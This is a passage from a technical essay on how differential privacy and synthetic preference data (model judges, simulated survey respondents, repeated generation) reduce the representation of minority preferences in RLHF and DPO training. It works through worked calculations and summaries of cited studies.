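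Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, reach a similar result for label privacy. Their algorithm estimates the best answer to each prompt, and its expected loss shrinks exponentially with n/H, where n is the number of comparisons and H measures how hard the problem is. H is larger when, for example, two answers are almost equally good. Adding privacy does not change H as n tends to infinity.

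Both results are credible for the average, but they assume that a trusted party holds the real records and adds noise to a calculation over all of them. That noise matters less as the number of records grows. Randomized response adds noise to each record separately, so collecting more records doesn't reduce the proportion of information lost. At ε = 1, the effective sample size is 21% of n however large n is, so a developer needs about 4.7 times as many records to get the same precision as without noise.

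The number of parameters matters too. He and Zhou find that privacy often adds only a lower-order term to the data requirement, but they state this for a constant ε and a constant number of parameters. For one of their algorithms, the error bound is of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \left(\frac{\sqrt{d}}{N\varepsilon}\right)^{2/3}$$

where N is the number of prompts. The privacy term is the smaller one only when N exceeds about d²/ε⁴. At ε = 1, that is four million prompts for a layer with 2,000 parameters. For a full model with three billion parameters, it is about nine billion billion.

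This bound describes the worst case, and real training may do better. Jiang and colleagues found that 20 directions accounted for 89% of the variation in a model's gradients, which suggests that far fewer than d parameters matter. But they measured only 32 gradients, which can't vary in more than 32 directions, so the finding is weak evidence.

A dataset can also be large enough overall but contain too little data on some subjects. In Chen and Tan's analysis, each comparison makes up a fixed share of the dataset as n grows, so even the rarest one eventually appears many times, but a real dataset has a fixed size. Suppose that 50 of 100,000 comparisons concern religious advice in medical decisions, and that the model can learn about this subject only from them. At ε = 0.1, the full dataset is a thousand times larger than Cho and Sun's threshold of 100, but these 50 comparisons fall below it.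 Their proof that some loss from privacy is unavoidable uses a similar case, in which two possible worlds differ only in the best answer to one rare kind of prompt. A private method's output cannot depend strongly on the few records that would distinguish the two worlds.

More data helps only if it contains the relevant comparisons. Chen and Tan prove that if the available comparisons provide no information about how two answers rank, no algorithm can be sure of finding the better one, however large the dataset is.

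Even unlimited data on every subject would not help a minority whose prompts look like everyone else's. Chen and Tan, like Cho and Sun, assume that each answer to a prompt has one true reward for all users. The majority's answer then counts as best, so a private model that always gives it has no error by Chen and Tan's measure, even though it never gives the minority the answer they want.

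## How privacy noise falls on small groups

Some groups ask about things that hardly anyone else does, so a model could learn their preferences separately. Privacy protection can still harm these groups more than large ones. Label noise may leave them too few usable records, clipping reduces the influence of unusual records most, and limits on each person's contribution hurt groups represented by only a few people. Studies have measured unequal harm in classifiers, image generators and language models trained on ordinary text. For preference data, the effects are calculated except where a study reports a result.

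### What a flipped label is worth

Suppose a group chooses A over B in a share p of its comparisons, and randomized response flips each label with probability q. A recorded A is either a real A that survived or a B that flipped. The expected share of A in the noisy records is therefore

$$s = (1-q)\,p + q\,(1-p) = q + (1-2q)\,p$$

At ε = 1, q is about 27%, so a group that chooses A 70% of the time appears to choose it 59% of the time. An analyst who knows q can recover an estimate of p by subtracting q from the observed share and dividing by 1 − 2q. The division removes the bias but also magnifies chance errors. With n comparisons, the variance of the corrected estimate is

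$$\frac{s(1-s)}{n\,(1-2q)^2}$$

When opinion is near evenly split, s(1 − s) and p(1 − p) are both close to ¼. The variance is then about the same as for (1 − 2q)²n noise-free records, so the effective sample size at ε = 1 is 21% of n. Zhang and colleagues prove a matching result for reward models trained under randomized response. With one comparison per person, their bound on the model's error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2q), which is 2.2 at ε = 1.

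The 21% figure is too high for groups with one-sided opinions. It falls to 19% for a group that chooses A 70% of the time and to 5% for a group that chooses A 95% of the time. Records from a nearly unanimous group contain little random variation before noise is added, so the flips increase that variation by a larger proportion.

Here are the 95% margins of error for three groups that all choose A 70% of the time.

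| Comparisons from the group | Margin without noise | Margin at ε = 1 | Plausible range at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | ±1 point | ±2 points | 68% to 72% |
| 200 | ±6 points | ±15 points | 55% to 85% |
| 50 | ±13 points | ±29 points | 41% to 99% |

The noise makes every group's margin of error 2.3 times as large. This hardly matters for the largest group, but the range for the smallest now includes 50%, so an analyst can no longer tell which answer most of that group prefers. Census figures for small places have the same problem.

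With 50 comparisons, the noisy labels fail to show a majority for A about 12% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the original labels. The group would need about 110 comparisons for its margin of error to exclude 50%, instead of about 20 without noise. Weakening privacy to ε = 4 would also help, bringing the margin for 50 comparisons back to about 13 points.

These calculations treat the group's records as the only evidence about its preferences. A model that also uses similar comparisons by other people may do better, if those people share the group's preferences.

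### Without correction, the reference model fills the gap

If a developer trains on the flipped labels as if they were real, every preference becomes weaker, and the trained model stays closer to the reference model. This result is derived from the training formulas, and no study appears to have tested it group by group.

In the Bradley-Terry model, A's best-fitting reward lead over the other option is log(s/(1 − s)), where s is the share of records favouring A. Privacy noise flips some records, which pulls s towards one half and shrinks the lead.

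| Group chooses A | Lead from the original labels | Lead from flipped labels, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.89 |
| 100% | no limit | 1.00 |

Mild preferences lose a little over half their strength, and strong ones lose more. Even a unanimous group can't give its answer a lead greater than ε.

With a smaller lead, the reference model's odds matter more, because training multiplies them by the exponential of the lead divided by β. Suppose the reference model answers the group's questions with A only 1% of the time, and β is 0.1. Training on the original labels of the group that prefers A 70% of the time would produce a model that answers A 98% of the time. Training on the flipped labels would produce a model that answers A only 30% of the time. This second model would still usually answer B, which the group usually rejects, because the reference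 model almost always answered B.

If the reference model had given both answers equally often, the flips would have made little difference, and the trained model would still give A 98% of the time. Uncorrected noise therefore does the most harm to groups whose preferences differ from what the reference model already writes, while groups that agree with the reference model may not notice the noise.

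The flips cannot reverse a preference on average, because

$$s - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2q)\,\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

and 1 − 2q is positive for any ε above zero. A flip is equally likely in either direction, so the more popular answer loses more votes than it gains but stays ahead. In the pooled example, where A won 22.5% of comparisons, the flips raised its share to 37%, still short of half. With thousands of comparisons, chance is very unlikely to reverse that order. A check of which answer ranks first would therefore find nothing wrong with the overall result, even if the leads had shrunk a great deal or a small group's own ranking had changed by chance.

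Jiang and colleagues measured the average shrinkage across all users. Their reward margin is β times the average change in the log odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one, from the reference model to the trained one. With β at 0.1, the margins for the three-billion-parameter Qwen model convert as follows.

| Training | Reward margin | Typical change in the odds of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
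| DPO, no privacy | 0.393 | 51 times |
| PrivDPO, ε = 1 | 0.316 | 24 times |
| Randomized response, uncorrected, ε = 1 | 0.109 | 3 times |
| Private gradient descent, ε = 16 | 0.01 | 1.1 times |

Uncorrected randomized response cut the margin by 72%, but the share of test pairs that the model ranked correctly fell only from 64.8% to 60.3%. Accuracy depends only on which answer ranks higher, so it doesn't reflect most of the drop in margin. Private gradient descent barely changed the model, which had a test loss of 0.688, compared with 0.693 for the reference model.

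These results fit the derivation but do not prove it. Each model saw the data only once, so the margins also depend on how fast it learned. And an average margin can't show whether records from small groups changed the model less than other records did.

Correcting for the flips removes the systematic shrinkage, but the estimate for a small group can then be far off by chance. In the example with 50 comparisons, the corrected lead could plausibly be anywhere from −0.4 to 4.6. At β = 0.1, the lower end would make A about 40 times less likely relative to B than it was in the reference model.

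### How clipping discounts dissent

Private gradient descent can disadvantage a group even before it adds noise, because clipping shortens the longest gradients most, and these come from records that contradict what the model has learned.

Suppose many people compare the same two answers, and 80% choose A. Let f be the probability of choosing A that the model has learned so far. A vote for A moves the model by an amount proportional to 1 − f, and a vote for B moves it the other way by an amount proportional to f. Training settles where the two pulls balance:

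$$0.8\,(1-f) = 0.2\,f$$

The solution is f = 0.8, which matches the share of votes for A. At that point, the gradient from each vote for B is four times as large as the gradient from each vote for A, so the 20% of voters who chose B balance the 80% who chose A.

Now let the developer clip every gradient at 0.4 of the maximum length. The votes for B can no longer pull with a force of 0.8, so the balance becomes

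$$0.8\,(1-f) = 0.2 \times 0.4$$

This gives f = 0.9, so the model learns that 10% of people prefer B, half the true share. With a clipping limit of 0.1, the share it learns falls to 2.5%. More data would not correct the error, because clipping changes the point at which training settles.

This calculation covers a single pair of answers and leaves out the noise. It applies to both DPO and reward models because they use the same logistic loss. Cho and Sun's method largely avoids the problem, and randomized response and PrivDPO do not use clipping.

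### What classifiers showed, and the dispute over why

Researchers first measured this kind of unequal loss in classifiers. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained a model to recognise handwritten digits after cutting the examples of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500. Trained without privacy protection, the model recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. Trained with private gradient descent at an ε of about 6, it recognised 77% of 8s and 98% of 2s.

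Early in ordinary training, the average gradient for 8s was at least four times as long as for common digits. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so the model depended heavily on those few gradients. Clipping without noise lowered accuracy on 8s only to 93%, so most of the damage came from clipping and noise together. The researchers found similar patterns for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English, which they had also made rare in the training data.

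Group size only partly explains which groups lose accuracy under privacy. In the 2019 study, reptiles did well under privacy despite being a rare class of animals. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) emphasized gradient size, because even an overrepresented group can lose more accuracy if its data are complex and its gradients large. It proposed a separate clipping limit for each group as a remedy.

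*Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues, 2022) argues that clipping does the most harm by changing the direction of the combined gradient. Clipping some records more than others turns the training step away from the groups whose records are clipped most, and the error builds up over training. If clipping only shortened the step, a developer could compensate by taking larger steps. In a test on the digits without added noise, a model trained with only the error in length recognised 93.5% of the rare 8s, while one trained with only the error in direction recognised 84.1%.

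The two explanations overlap, because unequal gradient sizes are one cause of the change in direction. In the 80/20 example, the votes for B have longer gradients, so clipping shortens them more. The two sides then no longer cancel at the true share, and the combined gradient points towards A.

Esipova and colleagues address the cause they identified by scaling all gradients down by a common factor instead of shortening only the long ones. This would keep the balance in the example at 80%. The developer also doesn't need to know who belongs to which group.

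Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested these claims on six datasets at ε = 5. On four of them, privacy significantly widened the accuracy gap between two groups, or two classes of digit. The result depended on the measure. For income prediction, the gap widened in accuracy but not in how well the model ranked people. For employment prediction, it widened in ranking but not in accuracy.

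An earlier study suggested that the gap appears mainly because developers reuse training settings chosen for non-private models. Demelius and colleagues found that tuning the settings for the private model narrowed the accuracy gap on three datasets but removed the harm from privacy on only one. Common scaling narrowed the gap on two of the six datasets, with or without this tuning. It seldom made things worse, so it is a reasonable precaution, but developers can't rely on it to narrow the gap.

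Training for the worst-served group has produced the most encouraging result. Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*, compared ordinary training with worst-group training, which minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. With ordinary training, strong privacy widened the gap between the best- and worst-served groups, from 56 to 77 percentage points for face images. With worst-group training, strong privacy narrowed the gap on four of five datasets, including from 51 to 6 points for face images.

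Hansen and colleagues suggest that noise stops the model from fitting its training data too closely, a safeguard that worst-group training needs to work well. But one of the four improvements, for blog topics, was a change from 0.078 to 0.077, far smaller than the variation between runs. Noise could also sharply lower the overall score, which fell from 0.90 to 0.34 out of 1 on American product reviews. A narrower gap doesn't help the minority if it narrows because the model fails almost everyone.

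The closest equivalent in preference training is Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin-RLHF, which favours the group with the lowest reward. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that MaxMin-RLHF needs a minority share of about 20% before the minority's results approach the majority's. With less data, the method can't estimate the minority's preferences accurately enough to favour that group. The test did not involve privacy, and label noise would reduce the usable data further.

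### Later tests on language models

*De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues, 2024) compares versions of DistilGPT2, a small language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text with and without private gradient descent. It measures how much more toxic the model's writing is after prompts about women than after prompts about men, and how often the model rates a stereotyped sentence as more likely than its opposite.

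| Model | Toxicity gap | Stereotyped sentence preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.018 | 60.2% |
| No privacy | 0.016 | 57.3% |
| ε = 3 | 0.052 | 60.1% |
| ε = 10 | 0.079 | 58.4% |
| ε = 20 | 0.087 | 58.2% |

The stereotype scores resemble the drift described above. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the preference for stereotypes, while fine-tuning at ε = 3 left it almost unchanged. The toxicity gap does not fit this account, because private training made it wider than in the original model, and weaker privacy widened it further. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the extra bias to gradients that converge at different rates for different groups. They used the same learning rate and a small batch size of 16 for every model, which may have disadvantaged the private ones.

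A newer test points partly the other way. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, examined VaultGemma-1B, a one-billion-parameter model whose developers used differential privacy throughout its initial training, at ε = 2. On one set of sentence pairs, it preferred the stereotyped sentence 58% of the time, compared with 63% and 64% for two non-private models. But on one measure of respectful language in text the models wrote, VaultGemma had the smallest gap between men and women with one set of prompts and the largest with another.

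The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of privacy, because one of the non-private models comes from a newer family and the other is twice as large. Tenorio and colleagues also found that the models performed close to chance on multiple-choice questions and on predictions from tables, so those results are weak evidence about bias.

A lower stereotype score does not show that a model has kept minority preferences. Stereotypes are common patterns in text, so a model that learns all patterns less firmly may repeat fewer stereotypes and also learn less about rare views. Outside text, group size is also a poor predictor of how much privacy protection harms a group. *Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026) found that it can degrade generated images more for underrepresented groups, but not for all of them.

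None of these experiments trained a language model on human preferences. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists the tradeoff between privacy and performance for users with differing preferences as an open problem.

### When a few people speak for a group

A group's records may come from very few people. A vendor might have only four annotators who know a particular religious tradition, and each might make 50 comparisons about it. If the privacy guarantee covers single records, the relevant count is the group's 200 comparisons, but if it covers everything a person contributed, the number of annotators matters more.

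With randomized response, asking each person for more comparisons makes matters worse, because every label then needs protection at ε/m. A person's m labels are together worth

$$m \left(\frac{e^{\varepsilon/m}-1}{e^{\varepsilon/m}+1}\right)^{2}$$

noise-free comparisons, if her answers are independent and near evenly split. At ε = 1, one comparison is worth 0.21, ten are worth 0.025 in total, and 100 are worth 0.0025. The best policy under this method is to use one comparison per person and discard the rest. Two hundred people who make one comparison each then supply the equivalent of 43 noise-free records. The four annotators supply less than one.

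A cap can also remove a topic by accident. Suppose someone makes 100 comparisons, two of which concern religion and medicine, and the developer keeps ten at random. The chance that at least one of those two is kept is 19%.

Methods that add noise to training updates can use all of a person's comparisons but limit that person's total influence. Under Zhang and colleagues' method, for example, the four annotators count as four people no matter how much they contribute.

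Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested a similar limit on a model that predicted the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users. Each selected user's posts produced one update, which the researchers clipped as a whole before adding noise. The private model was about as accurate overall as the ordinary one, but it used fewer different words. It was less accurate for people with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words and more accurate for those with very small ones. The researchers explain that simple posts produce short updates that point in similar directions, while more varied posts produce long updates that clipping shortens. The gain for small vocabularies was partly artificial, because the researchers had replaced emojis and rare words with a single, easy-to-predict symbol.

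Better methods can reduce these losses only so far, because the guarantee caps the influence of k people at a factor of e^(kε) when δ is zero. Suppose a developer wants to tell whether a group unanimously prefers A or B, and to be right at least 95% of the time in either case. The correct conclusion must then be at least 19 times as likely when it is true as when it is false, which requires

$$k \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 19}{\varepsilon}$$

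That is three people at ε = 1 and 30 at ε = 0.1. Randomized response with one comparison per person needs far more, about 11 people at ε = 1 and 1,100 at ε = 0.1. The four annotators are too few for any method at ε = 0.1, even if each of them made more comparisons.

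## Generating preference data: where minority values drop out

A developer with only four annotators from a religious tradition could ask a language model to produce thousands more comparisons. But a preference appears in the generated data only if the model writes answers that express it and a judge sometimes picks them. Researchers have separately measured how often preferences are lost at several of these stages. The examples that combine stages, or apply these losses to a group of a given size, are calculated rather than measured.

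### Candidate answers

Raters can choose only among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot about struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, a religious rater's choice shows which secular reply she minds least.

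To find out how common this is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose between four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. One was a Llama model's default answer. The researchers had edited the other three so that two sat at opposite ends of a value dimension and one was balanced. The main analysis covers two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival values (economic and physical security) versus self-expression.

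People in every country differed widely on both. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to classify the results. In English, almost all the models' scores fell on the secular, self-expressive side, in a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. This lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

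When a model wrote four answers to each prompt, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. Making the model's choice of words more random did not reliably increase these shares. If the four answers are independent, 15% per set means that about 4% of single answers are traditional, so about 8% of two-answer comparisons pair a traditional answer with another kind. If 5% of raters want traditional answers, about 38 of every 10,000 comparisons will let one of those raters express that preference.

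Zhang, Milli and colleagues also tested whether training could work with such candidates. They took prompts from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset with an unusually varied group of annotators, and compared answers from three sources: one Llama model, the 21 models originally used in PRISM, and one Llama model told to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". A GPT-4o judge labelled every comparison in favour of a single value, such as tradition. The researchers then used four methods, including DPO, to try to steer Llama models towards that value.

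With ordinary candidates, the fine-tuned models beat the original model only about half the time. With deliberately dissimilar candidates, they beat it about 70% to 90% of the time. The share of candidate sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%. A single model asked for dissimilar answers worked better than 21 models writing independently.

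The negative result is strong because training failed even though every label favoured the target value. The positive result is weaker evidence about minorities. It doesn't show that a preference held by 5% of raters would survive once a developer pooled it with everyone else's. The same GPT-4o judge also labelled the data and scored the outcome, and the dissimilar answers reflect one model's version of diversity. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model can produce many different answers without covering the positions people hold.

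The researchers used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them not in English, by 3,603 annotators. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the median annotator took part in 26 conversations. This lets developers see where people disagree and begin to tell lasting minority views from careless clicks.

The same limit applies to most data that developers call human, since a model usually writes those answers too. It erases a preference when a developer replaces records that contained it with generated ones that don't.

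### Model judges

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. With many human raters, about 60 of every 100 labels will favour A. A model judge that estimates this split correctly but always picks the more popular answer will favour A every time.

Suppose 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B. A judge that always picks A agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A judge that picks A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time reproduces the human split but agrees with a random person only 52% of the time. A developer who selects judges by the usual accuracy test, agreement with individual human labels, will therefore choose the one that removes the minority view.

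Majority voting over repeated judgments, as in Banerjee and colleagues' pipeline, has nearly the same effect. With 32 votes per pair, a response with a 60% chance of winning each vote would get the label about 87% of the time, and one with a 70% chance would get it about 99% of the time. Drawing a single vote, or storing the share of votes as the label, would keep the split.

Even then, the judge's split may differ from the human one. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias in AI labels as this difference. Ordinary preference training can remove B even when the labels faithfully record a 60–40 split, as in the earlier averaging examples. But human records at least let a developer look for groups of raters and train on them separately, whereas no second group can be found if every label favours A.

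A judge model's ratings also tend to be closer to those of some groups than others. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open models rate how offensive, polite or intimate short texts were on a five-point scale. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the five ratings with the ratings of annotators whose gender, age, race and education they knew. With no instructions about identity, the models on average came closest to White and college-educated annotators. Models tuned to follow instructions, which developers normally use as judges, also put most of their probability on one or two ratings. Their spread averaged 0.27 on a measure from 0 to 1, compared with 0.92 for the same kinds of model before tuning.

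Telling the judge whose view to take, an obvious remedy, brought tuned models' ratings closer to those of White annotators and men but further from those of Black and Asian annotators and women. Agreement fell most on offensiveness.

| Instruction | Task | How the group's real ratings differ from the average | How the instruction moved tuned judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer as a Black annotator | Offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
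| Answer as a woman | Offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Answer as an Asian annotator | Politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

These figures are on a scale from 0 to 1. The judges exaggerated one real difference, produced one that did not exist, and moved in the wrong direction on a third. Larger models matched people better overall but did not respond better to a profile. The average losses were small, and each text had only about six ratings, so a group's "real" distribution for any one text comes from very few people. The tasks also involved rating single texts, not choosing between chatbot answers. Still, the results are a reason to check a judge against members of a group before using it to represent them.

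Some developers give the judge written principles instead, and whoever writes them decides which values count. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that people with authority over human annotators, such as project managers or clients, also often decide which values to prioritise. Using a model to condense public opinion into principles can lose minority views too. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions and asked participants whether theirs was a minority view. Every model tested wrote summaries that represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else.

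### Simulated respondents

A developer can also have a model play many different people and record each one's choice. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that studies of this method consistently find that simulated people vary too little and that models flatten or caricature groups.

Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, against the 2,012 people in Singapore's World Values Survey sample. They gave the model 14 facts about each person, including age, religion, ethnicity and occupation, and generated 30 sets of answers per person. The model's averages were moderately close to the human ones, but the standard deviation of its answers was only 24% as large. Here are four of the 27 questions, which ask whether something is justifiable on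 a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

| Subject | Human average | Model average | Human spread | Model spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death penalty | 4.70 | 5.39 | 2.99 | 0.64 |
| Euthanasia | 4.06 | 4.34 | 3.17 | 1.18 |
| Homosexuality | 3.38 | 5.05 | 2.99 | 2.08 |
| Theft | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.00 |

On eight questions, all 60,360 simulated respondents gave the same answer. Losing the view that theft is sometimes justifiable will trouble few people, but the death penalty is a more serious case because Singaporeans disagree about it strongly and the simulated respondents hardly do. Simulated answers about homosexuality retained the most variation, and Lam and colleagues suggest that the model represents it as an ongoing moral dispute in Singapore. The model's average on that question was still 1.7 points too high.

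Part of the shrinkage is predictable because two people with the same age, religion and job often disagree, so a model that gives its best guess for each profile produces less variety than the population has. Adding more facts to the profile may not solve this. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) simulated respondents from 30 European countries with two small models. Adding the country's name to a basic profile raised the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages from about zero to 0.52, but further details did not consistently improve the results. The models barely predicted how individuals within a country differed. An average of neighbouring countries' real survey results estimated a country's attitudes more accurately than either model.

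The models in that study had seven and eight billion parameters. Larger models may do better, but the result from Singapore shows that they can lack variety too. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) reports that on some questions with several permitted answers, no simulated respondent chose certain options.

*Synthetic social data* (2025) reports that samples of just 16 real people gave more reliable estimates of population responses than the models tested. This is a good reason to ask real people, but a sample of 16 is too small to find minority views reliably. A view held by 5% of the population would be missing from 44% of such samples.

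### Building preference data from survey answers

Large surveys already contain minority views and have far more respondents than most annotation projects. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) turned answers from the Integrated Values Survey into preference data. The survey combines two long-running surveys and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries.

1. They selected 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching the national mix of sex, age and education.
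2. From 59 groups of survey questions, they kept the 41 that concern what people ought to do or value.
3. They gave a language model one person's profile and answers to one group of questions. The model wrote five everyday dilemmas, each with a short answer the person would probably prefer and one the person would probably reject.
4. A model expanded both answers to the length of a normal chatbot reply without changing their position.

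The third step would produce 410,000 examples if everyone had answered every group of questions, but the paper reports about 500,000. A person who ranks family far above work might be the basis for an invented user who asks whether to turn down a promotion in another city. The person never saw this dilemma or either answer, so the label is inferred from their survey responses.

PLURAL is the strongest case that generation can add values instead of removing them. Agarwal and colleagues could not recruit enough people in Malaysia and Zimbabwe to evaluate the finished models, but they could still train on survey answers from both countries. They also compared PLURAL with data generated from invented personas, using the same procedure and the same number of examples. For India, training on the persona data reduced the model's error on a separate measure of national culture by 7.0%, while training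 on PLURAL reduced it by 18.1%, so the real answers evidently contained information that the personas lacked.

To test whether differences between countries survived the conversion, the researchers trained a classifier to guess which of five countries a person came from. It was right 89.4% of the time using the original survey answers and 78.0% using the generated examples, compared with 20% for random guessing. The conversion therefore kept most of the signal but lost some.

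Their test of variation within countries is weaker. They measured the distance between each pair of respondents before and after generation, divided the distances in each dataset by that dataset's average, and found that the two distributions were nearly the same. Because of that division, the test would have shown no change even if generation had halved every difference between people. Some of the distance between respondents in the generated data may also come from random variation in the dilemmas. A stricter test would check whether the people with unusual survey answers are still unusual in the generated data.

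Sampling also limits which minorities appear. A value held by 1% of a country's population has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100 respondents. Using the full survey would reduce this risk, and the researchers designed the procedure so others could apply it to all 92 countries.

Agarwal and colleagues then used DPO to train a separate Llama model for each of five countries. The main test used GLOBE, an older study of cultural differences based on 17,300 middle managers. Training on PLURAL reduced the models' error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). In 66% of blind comparisons with the original model, people from India, Brazil and Japan judged the trained model's answers more typical of their country. The result for Brazil alone, 58%, could be due to chance. So could the overall 57% preference for the PLURAL models over models trained on Community Alignment.

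Both tests reward agreement with a country's average or typical values. A model could pass them while giving no weight to the country's minorities, and training on 100 pooled respondents would tend to produce that result. Training also removed much of the diversity in the generated data. The five models trained with DPO kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' GLOBE profiles, compared with 30% when models were trained to imitate the preferred answers directly.

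### Repeated generation

Generated data often come from models that were trained on generated data. Suppose 1% of people hold a value and a developer collects 200 records at random from the population. The chance that none of the records contains the value is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. Suppose a model then learns the exact mix of values in those records and generates 200 new ones to train the next model, which does the same. Once one set of records lacks the value, every later set will lack it too.

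If the value survives the first set, its share then drifts at random. Two records might become four in the next set, or one, or none. Gains and losses balance, so the average share over many chains stays at 1%. But each chain ends with either all 200 records expressing the value or none, so the value must take over in 1% of chains and disappear in the other 99%. It is gone by the fifth set in about 54% of chains and by the tenth in about 71%.

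Models that train repeatedly on model output deteriorate, and rare content is usually among the first things they lose. Researchers call this model collapse. They agree that training on generated data alone leads to it but disagree about how much human data prevents it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable without any real data and says that a high enough share of real data is critical. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% real data makes a difference, while *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that small fixed shares are not enough and that models need more real data than earlier work implied.

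In the 1% example, both sides are partly right. The table shows what happens in the long run if some of each new set of 200 records comes from people instead of the previous model.

| Human records in each set of 200 | How often the value is missing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99%, permanently |
| 2 | about 85% |
| 20 | about 45% |
| 100 | about 18% |
| 200 | 13% |

Two human records per set are enough to make the loss temporary, but the value is still missing most of the time. A developer who wants the value in most models needs far more human records. The calculation assumes that models copy proportions perfectly. A real model may reintroduce a value from its earlier training, or lose it faster by favouring common answers.

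*Position* (2026) argues that collapse threatens communities with little data, but notes that the most catastrophic results often come from unrealistic experiments that replace all real data in every round. It argues that subtler losses are a greater concern, because minority languages, dialects and viewpoints already have low probability and generated text can easily outnumber them. If developers keep old records while adding new ones, the originals remain but make up a smaller share of the data after each round.

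Standard quality measures can miss such changes. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small language model on human-written biographies, then retrained it five times on biographies that it had completed from short human openings. An index of how unequally it recognised men's and women's occupations rose from 13.2 to 19.4. Its perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, kept improving, but this was misleading because the researchers measured it on each round's training text, and generated text is easier to predict. The model's score on a general-knowledge test eventually fell from 42% to 32%, but it had hardly changed after the first round, when the occupation index had already risen to 15.8.

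When the model instead wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the gap widened to 18.8 after two rounds, then returned almost to its starting point as accuracy fell. Proskurina and colleagues studied stereotypes rather than preferences, but their experiment shows that a developer who tracks only perplexity could see steady progress while groups fare worse.

Preference data add another cause of loss, because people or judges select the better answers in every round. Suppose half the answers are of type A and half of type B, and A wins 60% of the comparisons between them. If only the winners train the next model, B's share falls to 45% after one round, 26% after five and 11% after ten. This happens even if the judge reproduces the 60–40 split exactly and the data are unlimited, so it doesn't depend on sampling error.

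Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, analyse a similar process with two selectors, a company that filters what its model learns and a public that decides which outputs to share. If the two share any favourite answers, only those survive. If they share none, the company's favourites survive, and the public's preferences only decide among them. The theory assumes that original human data become a negligible share of the total and that preferences never change, so it describes where unchecked selection leads and does not cover a developer who keeps collecting human data.

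Filtering generated data for quality can worsen the loss of minority values if the filter judges quality against too narrow a set of examples. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, study organisations, such as hospitals, that can't pool their data and so compare generated examples with their own incomplete records. They prove that this speeds up collapse, because the filter discards rare examples that are missing locally but real elsewhere. Building a shared reference from several organisations, without exchanging the raw data, reduced the loss of diversity. By the same logic, a company whose annotators include no Muslims could discard a realistic answer about consulting an imam because it resembles nothing in the company's records.

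### Generation under differential privacy

When a developer generates data under differential privacy, both the privacy noise and the generator's limits can reduce rare content. One approach is to train a generator on human records with private gradient descent and release only its output. Clipping and noise during training can make the generator understate a rare value, and a sample of its output may then omit that value entirely. If private training cuts a value's share from 1% to 0.5%, the chance that it is missing from 200 generated records rises from 13% to 37%.

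Another approach, similar to Apple's method for emails, leaves the generator unchanged and uses private votes to choose among its texts. Suppose a model writes 1,000 candidate answers and each person votes for the one closest to her own view. Fifty of these people want an imam involved in medical decisions. A trusted party adds Laplace noise to each count at ε = 1 and keeps the answers whose noisy count is above seven. On average, fewer than one answer with no votes passes this cutoff.

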